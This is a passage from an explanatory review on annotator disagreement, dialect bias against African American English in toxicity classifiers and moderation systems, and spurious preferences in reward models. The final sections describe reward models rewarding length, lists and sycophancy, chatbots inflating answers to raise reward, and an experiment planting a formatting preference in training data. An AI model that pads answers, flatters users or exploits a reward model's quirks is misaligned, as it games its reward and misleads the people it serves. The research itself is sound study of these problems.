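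Other filters look only at how much each person agrees with the rest, without using test questions. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) gives a rule that marks workers as spammers if their agreement scores fall more than one standard deviation from the average for the task. If scores on one such measure followed a bell curve, about a sixth of workers would fall that far below the average even with no spammers among them.

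In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three filters that use annotators' labels to detect spammers. They could find only two suitable datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. One contained safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers. On the safety ratings, two of the filters were somewhat useful when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of people. On the survey, no filter was ever more accurate than assuming that there were no spammers. Removing more people made the filters less accurate and moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels alone.

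Researchers can also keep all the annotators and discard the items on which annotators disagree, as NVIDIA did with its most disputed preference pairs. Suppose a team keeps only the posts of types X and Y on which three annotators are unanimous. For type X, 21.6% of posts are unanimously offensive and 6.4% unanimously harmless, so 77% of the remaining posts have the label "offensive". For type Y, the figure is 23%. The gap is 54 points, much wider than after a majority vote, and the team has discarded 72% of the ambiguous posts.

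Discarding items that annotators disagree on from a test set also hides how models handle them. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that on ChaosNLI, a collection of inference pairs with 100 labels each, models were almost perfect on the pairs where people agreed and no better than chance on those where people disagreed.

### Training on the spread of labels

The simplest alternative to a vote is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with the Wikipedia comments. Such a target is known as a soft label. In training, a classifier is penalised according to the gap between its prediction and the target. If p_c is the share of annotators who chose label c and q_c is the probability that the classifier gives it, the penalty is:

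−Σ_c p_c log q_c

If six of ten annotators call a comment an attack, the cross-entropy loss averaged over their labels is lowest when the classifier gives "attack" a probability of 0.6. A majority vote replaces those labels with a single target of 1, so training pushes the classifier towards a probability of 1 even though four annotators disagreed.

A team can get much the same effect by keeping each annotator's label as a separate training example. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on a label drawn at random from the annotators' answers in each round has, on average, the same objective as training on the shares directly. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* cites a large comparison from 2025 in which soft labels and separate labels both outperformed more complex methods at reproducing the spread of human answers.

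*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on soft labels with classifiers trained on majority labels, using inference pairs, politeness ratings and photos. With soft labels, accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference pairs and did not change significantly on the other two. KL divergence, which measures the distance between the predictions and the annotators' answers, fell on all three. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but its scores work out at 13% for inference, 16% for politeness and 32% for photos. Some reduction in divergence was to be expected, since only the soft-label classifiers had trained on the spread of answers.

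Soft labels keep the original 20-point gap between types X and Y. They also don't record who disagreed, so a 60–40 split between two groups looks the same as a 60–40 split within each group. A platform deciding whether to delete a comment must still set a cutoff, which can widen the gap again, as work on dialect bias shows.

### Modelling individual annotators

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) took the vote after training instead of before it. They point out that different people label different comments, so two comments with the same insult can get opposite majority labels, even if each annotator is perfectly consistent. Their classifier works in three steps:

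1. A shared BERT model turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. A separate output layer for each annotator uses these numbers to predict that person's label. During training, each layer learns only from texts which that person labelled, while the shared part learns from all of them.
3. For a new text, the classifier predicts a label from every annotator and takes the majority.

They tested this on the Gab posts that 18 research assistants had labelled for hate speech. In predicting the majority's label, the new classifier had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority votes. The new classifier raised fewer false alarms but also missed more of the hate speech. On six emotions in Reddit comments, it did better than the majority-vote classifier on two and worse on four, though the ranges of scores mostly overlapped. Some annotators had labelled too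 few comments for their layers to learn from. With only the 53 annotators who had labelled the most comments, the new classifier did better on four of the six emotions.

The spread of the predicted votes also indicates which texts are contentious. On the Gab posts, the variance of the votes averaged 0.170 when the classifier was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, out of a maximum of 0.25. A platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators. But if the classifier chooses its final label by simple majority, a minority of the 18 annotators is still outvoted.

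*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a classifier's owner decide whose votes count. In its dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. The owner sets the makeup of a 12-person jury by traits such as gender, race and politics. The system picks annotators from the dataset who fit, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result. The owner can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

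The predictions use the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's groups. They were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives the same answer for everyone. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. This fits the later finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that demographics predict an individual's labels poorly.

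Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. On average, the share of non-white people in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. This suggests that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new outcomes were better. A jury also can't include views that are missing from the dataset, and predicting what someone would say doesn't mean they consent to the decision.

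In a January 2026 survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens find that researchers have moved from predicting one label to predicting the answers of individuals and groups and, most recently, the whole spread of answers. The most successful models share information between annotators while allowing each to differ. One way to do this is to represent each annotator by a short list of learned numbers, which needs far less data per person than a separate output layer. Deng and colleagues found that such representations significantly improved predictions on six of eight datasets, but the same people had labelled the training and test texts. Xu and Jurgens also note that most studies report differences between groups without saying what result would be fair. A later section covers work on combining rules for chatbot preferences.

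### Telling disagreement from carelessness

A common and partly correct objection to all these alternatives is that much of the disagreement may be carelessness, so preserving it preserves mistakes. If people contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, as in the finding mentioned earlier, two people with identical opinions would disagree on about 25% of yes-or-no questions. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. If the 25% applied there, annotators' opinions would differ in only about 22% of comparisons, and slips would account for the rest of the disagreement. A classifier trained on the spread of labels would learn these slips as though they were opinions.

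*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) describes three kinds of worker who disagree with the majority: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes and people who read the text differently. Only labels from the last kind should stay in the data. A single label doesn't show which kind of worker gave it, but several checks across many comments can help tell them apart.

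The most direct way to tell opinions from slips is to show people some of the same items again after a delay. People should mostly repeat their opinions but not their slips, although someone who is undecided may also change their answer. Response times and questions with obvious answers can help to identify people who are not reading. Fleisig and colleagues recommend both, because most spammers in their data could not be distinguished from genuine annotators by their labels alone. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. Someone who answers "no" to everything will often agree with the majority when most items are harmless, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a careful dissenter.

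Researchers can also test whether a model can predict a person's labels for unseen texts. Random clicking is unpredictable, so part of the disagreement was systematic in the work of Gordon and colleagues, whose model predicted labels better when given the annotators' identities. But someone who always gives the same answer is the easiest to predict, so the test is convincing only if the person's answers also vary with the text in a way that the model can predict.

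Even systematic disagreement may be an error, since a group of annotators can misread the instructions in the same way. When annotators are supposed to apply a written rule, their consistency doesn't show that they applied it correctly. One remedy is to ask annotators to explain their labels and have others judge whether the explanations make sense. Ivey and colleagues note that a 2024 project did this for inference pairs. This method takes more work than collecting labels alone, and it can't be applied to datasets whose annotators are no longer available.

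## Dialect bias in toxicity classifiers

In several widely used datasets, tweets in African American English (AAE) are labelled "offensive" or "abusive" more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on these datasets also flag harmless AAE tweets more often than other harmless tweets. Researchers have traced this skew from labels to predictions, but it is still unclear how much comes from annotators' judgments and how much from how dataset makers chose the tweets.

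### How a cutoff enlarges a skew

A classifier normally scores each possible label and outputs the highest-scoring one. This last step can enlarge a skew, much as a majority vote can. In the earlier example, a vote among three annotators labelled 65% of type X posts and 35% of type Y posts offensive. If a classifier can tell the two types apart but finds no other useful differences between posts, the scores for "offensive" that best fit those labels are 0.65 for type X and 0.35 for type Y. When it outputs the higher-scoring label, it flags every type X post and no type Y posts. The gap between the two types grows from 30 percentage points in the labels to 100 in the classifier's output.

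Real classifiers pick up other differences too, so scores vary within each type. Suppose the scores for types X and Y follow bell curves centred on 0.65 and 0.35, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier flags 77% of type X and 23% of type Y. A more cautious platform that deletes only posts scoring above 0.8 would delete 23% of type X and 1.2% of type Y. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but a post of type X is now more than 18 times as likely to be deleted as one of type Y.

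Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scores AAE text as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English on average. Ghimire introduces a teaching tool that lets users move the cutoff, and argues that the cutoff, which people set, does more harm than the biased score. But a single cutoff treats two dialects differently only if their scores differ, so the harm depends on both.

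### Labels in two Twitter datasets

In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that the commercial system Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. They then looked for a similar pattern in the labels of two datasets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. (Sap also led the later survey of annotators' racial attitudes described earlier.)

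Thomas Davidson and others published the first dataset in 2017. It has 24,783 tweets, which they found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the final label was "offensive" for 77% of the tweets. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the second in 2018. It combines a large random sample with extra tweets that had a negative tone and offensive words. Five crowd workers labelled each of its 99,996 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

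Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race or dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with a program that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016. The program used about 60 million tweets, and census data on the places they came from, to learn which words are typical of Black and of white Americans. It estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) and the probability that it is in "white-aligned" English.

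The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. Its correlations with the harmless label were −0.41 and −0.31, respectively. Correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset and 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta dataset.

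To check whether a single word was responsible, Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations after leaving out all tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations held up. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final -a. Many Black speakers use this form among themselves without hostility. Leaving out those tweets slightly raised the correlation with "abusive".

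### Errors on each dialect

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets held back from the same dataset. In the table, "wrongly flagged" is the share of tweets not labelled "offensive" (or "abusive") that the classifier gave that label. "Wrongly cleared" is the share of tweets not labelled harmless that it called harmless.

| Dataset | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly cleared |
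|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Davidson | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Founta | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Founta | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers were five to six times as likely to wrongly flag a tweet in African American English (AAE) as one in white-aligned English, and about seven times as likely to wrongly clear a tweet in white-aligned English as one in AAE. The 46.3% figure is based on a few hundred tweets at most, but the gap between the dialects is too large to be due to chance.

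The Davidson classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, because the test set contained very few AAE tweets that it could wrongly flag. It flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, but it was wrong on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets. The tweets not labelled offensive therefore made up at most 5.7/46.3, or about 12%, of the AAE tweets in the test set, and annotators had labelled the other 88% or more offensive. A program that called every AAE tweet offensive would have been at least 88% accurate on AAE, slightly higher than the real classifier's accuracy on white-aligned English.

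As with the Wikipedia comments, the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. If annotators labelled 880 of 1,000 AAE tweets offensive and 120 not, then at the rates above the classifier would flag about 56 of the 120 and nearly all of the 880, and score 94%. Nobody knows how many of the 880 were harmless tweets whose dialect the annotators had misread. If there were 200, for example, the classifier would have flagged about 256 of 320 harmless tweets, a false positive rate of 80%, and its true accuracy would be about 74%. The test would not reveal these errors, because it would count flagging those 200 tweets as correct.

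The unequal error rates do not by themselves prove that the labels are wrong. Even with perfect labels, a classifier trained on data in which 88% of AAE tweets are offensive would be more accurate if it classified ambiguous AAE tweets as offensive. The table shows that the classifiers' mistakes depend on dialect, or on words associated with it, but not whether the 88% figure is right.

### Tests on other tweets

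Sap and colleagues next ran both classifiers on two large collections of tweets that had no toxicity labels. The first was the collection used to build the dialect program. On it, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's average probabilities for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%, respectively.

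The second collection came from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, so this comparison did not depend on the dialect program. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for those by white people, and the figures for "abusive" were 10.8% and 7.4%. These smaller gaps make sense, since many African Americans don't use AAE on Twitter, or use it only sometimes.

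All these figures are averages of the classifiers' scores, before any cutoff. They don't show how many tweets a platform would delete, and the gap in deletions could be wider or narrower depending on the cutoff.

### Telling annotators the dialect

The best evidence that annotators contribute to the skew is an experiment in the same paper. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and had crowd workers on Mechanical Turk rate them in three versions of a task, with different people in each version and five ratings per tweet. In the control version, 110 people saw only the tweet. In the dialect version, 143 people also saw which dialect the program had detected. In the race version, 81 people learned that the author of an AAE tweet was probably Black. Everyone answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The researchers counted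 "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. These are the results for AAE tweets:

| Version | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Average | Offensive to you: "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to rate a tweet as offensive to anyone, but only the information about race made a significant difference to whether they found it offensive themselves. The text of the tweets was the same throughout, so the labelling of AAE as "offensive" depends at least partly on what annotators know, or are told, about the writer.

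The reason annotators changed their ratings is less clear. The instructions in the dialect and race versions named a dialect or race, but they also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and that AAE speakers consider the suffix "-ass" harmless. The race version included worked examples in which tweets by Black authors that used such words counted as not toxic. Annotators may have learned something true about AAE or simply followed the instructions. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and the paper reports no comparison with AAE speakers' ratings to show which version produced the closest match.

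The paper also gives these results only for AAE tweets, so readers can't check whether the longer instructions made people more lenient in general. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment shows that more information changes the labels, but not that it would have produced a fairer classifier.

### The same pattern in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a similar test on five datasets, including the one that Davidson and Weber had helped to create. They trained a simple classifier on each, using only counts of words and short phrases. They then applied all five classifiers to tweets by people who mostly used the language that Blodgett's program associates with Black Americans (1.1 million tweets) or with white Americans (14.5 million). The table shows the share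 of tweets that got each label.

| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta (2018) | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
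| Founta (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The only label that a classifier gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism", in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and the classifier gave it to fewer than 1% of tweets in either group. The result means little, because a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets in that dataset.

Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the tweets in Waseem's dataset. A classifier trained on their labels still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may have biases similar to those of other annotators. But many of the dataset's tweets came from the same keyword search as the Waseem and Hovy dataset, so the choice of tweets could explain the result just as well.

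Classifiers might also flag Black-aligned tweets more often because these tweets contain more of the words that classifiers treat as signs of abuse. The n-word in its -a spelling appears in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appears in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, for example, the Davidson classifier labelled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned ones as hate speech.

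Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities tend to persist. For the two largest datasets, though, the remaining disparity is mostly in which negative label a tweet gets. With the two negative labels combined, both classifiers flagged nearly every tweet containing either word, in both groups. The Founta classifier, for instance, labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets containing "bitch" as hateful and 92.5% as abusive, compared with 2.7% and 96.8% of white-aligned ones.

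However, these two words can explain only a small part of the original gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of nearly 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, the difference in how often people use them would account for at most about 3.5 of those points. The rest must come from other features of the text, possibly other swear words or harmless features of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues did not examine which words their classifiers relied on.

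### Skewed labels or skewed sampling

A classifier could learn to associate AAE with offensiveness even if annotators had labelled every tweet correctly. Abusive tweets make up no more than about 3% of the total, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so dataset makers search for them with keywords. A dataset might, for example, be built by searching for "bitch" and for "yankee", which Hatebase lists as an insult. The first search would bring in many AAE tweets, most of them with a swear word that annotators may rightly call offensive, while the second would bring in harmless tweets about baseball. Because the dataset would contain no AAE tweets about baseball, a classifier may treat any sign of the dialect as a sign of offence.

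There is good evidence that something like this happened. Davidson and colleagues say that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 dataset because some Hatebase terms common among its speakers were also more common on Twitter than other terms on the list. Sap and colleagues found that "yankees", "bird" and "charlie" had become signs of harmlessness in a classifier trained on that dataset, because all three are on the Hatebase list but usually mean something innocent. They also found that Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but at only 0.06 in a random sample from the dialect collection. Since the scoring system was the same each time, the difference must come from the tweets. (Part of it may be statistical, because a correlation tends to be lower when one group is rare.)

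A test called HateCheck also suggests that harmless training examples matter. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite its 2021 results for four classifiers. All four were almost perfect on harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea", but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues think the classifiers had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but little friendly use of slurs.

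Sampling can't explain the results of the priming experiment, though, because the tweets in all three versions were the same. Evidence from the Founta dataset also points to the labels. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) used a program to sort the words of 75,023 tweets into 30 topics. Two topics were strongly associated with the labels "abusive" and "hateful". One, which mixed swearing, personal attacks and pornography, was slightly less common in AAE. The other consisted of swear words typical of AAE. On average, it made up more than half of an abusive tweet that was very likely to be in AAE. Yet when the researchers read the tweets most typical of this topic, they doubted that most were meant to abuse anyone. One writer, for example, was complaining about having to go to Mississippi. The evidence is suggestive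 at best, because the researchers read only ten tweets per topic and don't say how annotators had labelled them.

Both 2019 studies also depend on a judgment about how toxic the two dialects really are. Sap and colleagues assume in a footnote that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects, and say that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about swearing. Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out real differences between their two groups of tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) goes further and treats all the AAE tweets in a sample of 20,000 as harmless, on the grounds that hate speech is rare.

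The conclusion about the unlabelled tweets holds even if hateful or abusive tweets aren't exactly as common in both dialects. The Founta classifier flagged 28.9% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful or abusive. If 9% of them really were, which is three times the upper estimate for tweets in general, more than two thirds of those flags would be wrong. The classifier also flagged 14.1% of white-aligned tweets, and most of those flags were probably wrong too, but speakers of AAE received about twice as many wrong flags.

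This argument works for abuse but less well for "offensive", because the meaning of that label is disputed. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, the Davidson dataset defined offensive language as containing offensive terms that are "not necessarily inappropriate". By that definition, a friendly tweet containing a swear word is correctly labelled, and the mistake is to delete it because of the label. But the dataset's makers also told annotators to judge the whole tweet in context rather than by particular words, and many of the same labels may be wrong by that standard.

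Skewed labels and skewed sampling probably both contribute, and no study has measured their shares. That would take a random sample of tweets in each dialect, labelled by people who speak it. The answer matters in practice because the remedies differ. New instructions or annotators can correct labels, but they can't supply the harmless AAE tweets that a keyword search never collected. (Later research has also tried to remove the bias from classifiers after training data has been collected.)

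### Reward models and dialect

Dialect also affects the scores of reward models, which chatbot developers rely on. Mire and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into AAE with a program that applies grammar and spelling rules, such as leaving out "is". AAE speakers had checked these rules in earlier work. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

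The reward models also scored answers in AAE lower than the same answers in standard English, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. Every model favoured standard English answers even when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn to reply in standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

These results depend heavily on the automatic conversion. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on pairs in which people wrote both versions, mostly from social media. On these, six models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. The human-written pairs aren't an ideal test either, because they had no prompts and looked little like a chatbot's answers. Still, a reward model might score a converted answer lower because the conversion rules made it unnatural, rather than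 because of a bias against AAE as people write it.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a newer study, used real AAE tweets to test language models directly. It reports that all six models assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an equivalent one in AAE, even after text in AAE. For example, "I'm going to stay in my room" was rated more likely than "Imma stay in my room". The paper also notes earlier findings that artificial AAE understates the effects of the real dialect, which makes it less likely that the automatic conversion explains all of Mire and colleagues' results.

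The right behaviour is harder to define here than for toxicity scores. Picking the better answer less often for AAE is clearly a fault, because it means worse service for people who write in AAE, but a preference for replies in standard English may not be. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less desirable than one that used standard English, while other research suggests that Black users want to choose for themselves. The cause is also uncertain. AAE is rare in the preference data behind these models, so annotators may never have had to choose between dialects.

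### Moderation systems in 2026

Many platforms now use language models to decide whether a post breaks a written policy, and these models could in principle take dialect into account. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages that expressed frustration or confrontation. Each message was written in both standard English and AAE, with the same content. Eighteen of the models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and all 19 were more likely to call them angry. The average difference in toxicity labels across all 19 models was 9 percentage points.

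Because the content was the same, this gap can't be due to AAE speakers writing about different things, which is the main doubt about the Twitter studies. The experiment is limited because it used only 20 messages and Törnberg produced the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features. It also can't show where the gap came from, because the models learned from huge amounts of ordinary text as well as from labels.

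Purpose-built moderation systems also have trouble with reclaimed slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial systems, found that they flagged too many reclaimed uses and too much harmless content about Black people. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had judged each post, and the majority considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed uses. The systems' agreement with these annotators was low, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 overall. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where only one system did better than chance, and only slightly (kappa 0.04).

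WildGuard, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, partly because its designers meant it for requests to chatbots, not for social media posts. The comparison was also uneven because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while WildGuard received only the text. Without information about the author, a system can't always tell a friendly use from a hostile one, however well it was trained.

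Changing the written policy helped one system, Google's ShieldGemma, which estimates the probability that a post breaks the rules and flags posts that score above 0.5. Chance and Chang added a sentence allowing reclaimed language. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones, and ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This is the threshold effect in reverse, since a modest drop in scores took many posts below the cutoff. But some hostile posts also moved closer to the cutoff or below it, so the change may let more abuse through.

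### The closure of Perspective

Perspective, the system that scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, will shut down on 31 December 2026. It belongs to Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and grew out of the collaboration behind the Wikipedia personal attack dataset. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and that the company will not help users move to another.

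At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied it. In 61 of them, researchers used it to judge language models' output or to find risky prompts, and 29 dealt with using it to filter toxic text out of training data. If Perspective scores harmless AAE as toxic, this filtering removes it, and models trained on the remaining text have less of the dialect to learn from.

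Researchers also trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective, or against benchmarks it had labelled. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular, because a classifier that copies Perspective's mistakes gets a better score. The Davidson test set has the same problem, but here a single company's system supplied the labels for much of the field. Hartmann and colleagues draw on earlier studies and do not measure how much this circularity increased the bias.

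Jigsaw also sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic. The scores that Sap and colleagues collected in December 2018 may therefore be a poor guide to the version now in use, and nobody will be able to repeat the comparison after the shutdown.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some evidence. Researchers can use these scores to keep measuring how Perspective treated AAE, but they can't find out why it did so, because Jigsaw never fully documented who the annotators were, how they worked or where the texts they labelled came from. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines and the different versions of the model before the records become harder to recover.

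## What reward models learn from human preferences

Any feature that helps a reward model predict which answer annotators preferred can raise an answer's score, whether or not it makes the answer better. If annotators choose answers formatted as lists slightly more often than others, the reward model may learn to give lists the higher score almost every time.

### How a slight preference becomes a rule

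Suppose annotators choose the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer is a list. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. This bonus is modest enough that a prose answer with clearly better content can still score higher. But when two answers have the same content, the list always scores higher, so a chatbot developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the list every time, although annotators chose it only about two times in three.

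In practice, two versions of an answer also differ in other small ways. If these differences shift the score gap with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the list version scores higher about 90% of the time.

A reward model can learn to reward a feature that annotators don't care about. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that traces models' reliance on irrelevant features to two causes, an average leaning towards the feature and a correlation between the feature and real quality. For example, complete answers tend to be long, so annotators who care only about completeness will mostly choose the longer answer. Because length is easier to detect than completeness, a reward model may learn to reward length, and will then reward padding as well.

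Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a preference for formatting in a reward model's training data. They took a dataset of preference pairs, removed those that contained lists or bold text, and added a few hundred pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had a list. These made up 0.7% of the data. On new pairs of the same kind, a reward model trained without the planted pairs chose the list 51% of the time, and one trained with them chose it 77.5% of the time. For bold text, the same proportion of planted pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. Because the planted pairs all favoured the format and no other pairs contained it, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a preference from very little evidence, but not how it learns a mild preference when some examples contradict it.

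### The history of length bias

Language models write longer answers after preference training, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) traced this mainly to reward models. Researchers had noticed the effect by 2020 but mostly blamed the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets and measured how closely its scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt. They then removed pairs from each dataset until longer answers were preferred as often as shorter ones, and trained again.

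| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | People | Votes on a website | Generated automatically |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer only a little more than half the time, yet length accounted for about half of the variation in the reward model's scores (0.72² = 0.52). After the data was balanced so that long and short answers won equally often, the model's accuracy fell close to chance, which suggests that it had learned little apart from length. Part of the drop may be due to the smaller amount of data left after balancing. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between length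 and score, so it does not guarantee an unbiased model.

Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently reward models predicted the preferred response in each training pair. On most pairs, confidence stayed near zero. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response, as did the great majority of the confident predictions that were wrong. The models had apparently learned from a small number of easy pairs and made little progress on the rest.

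Training a chatbot with the WebGPT reward model, which favoured longer answers, increased its average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among answers of similar length, the gain in reward was only 2% as large. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting chatbot beat the original in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the one trained with the real reward model (58%). Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers themselves.

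### Five features in rewritten answers

Ordinary preference data can't show which feature a reward model is responding to, because long answers also tend to contain more lists and technical terms. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated five features by rewriting answers:

- **Length:** more words without more substance.
- **Structure:** lists in place of prose.
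- **Jargon:** technical terms that the question doesn't call for. In one example, healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".
- **Sycophancy:** agreement with the user's views and wording.
- **Vagueness:** many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions. Since GPT-4o had rewritten both, any other changes that rewriting tends to introduce should largely cancel out.

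Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because many of the questions required expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about, which may have led them to judge vague answers more harshly.

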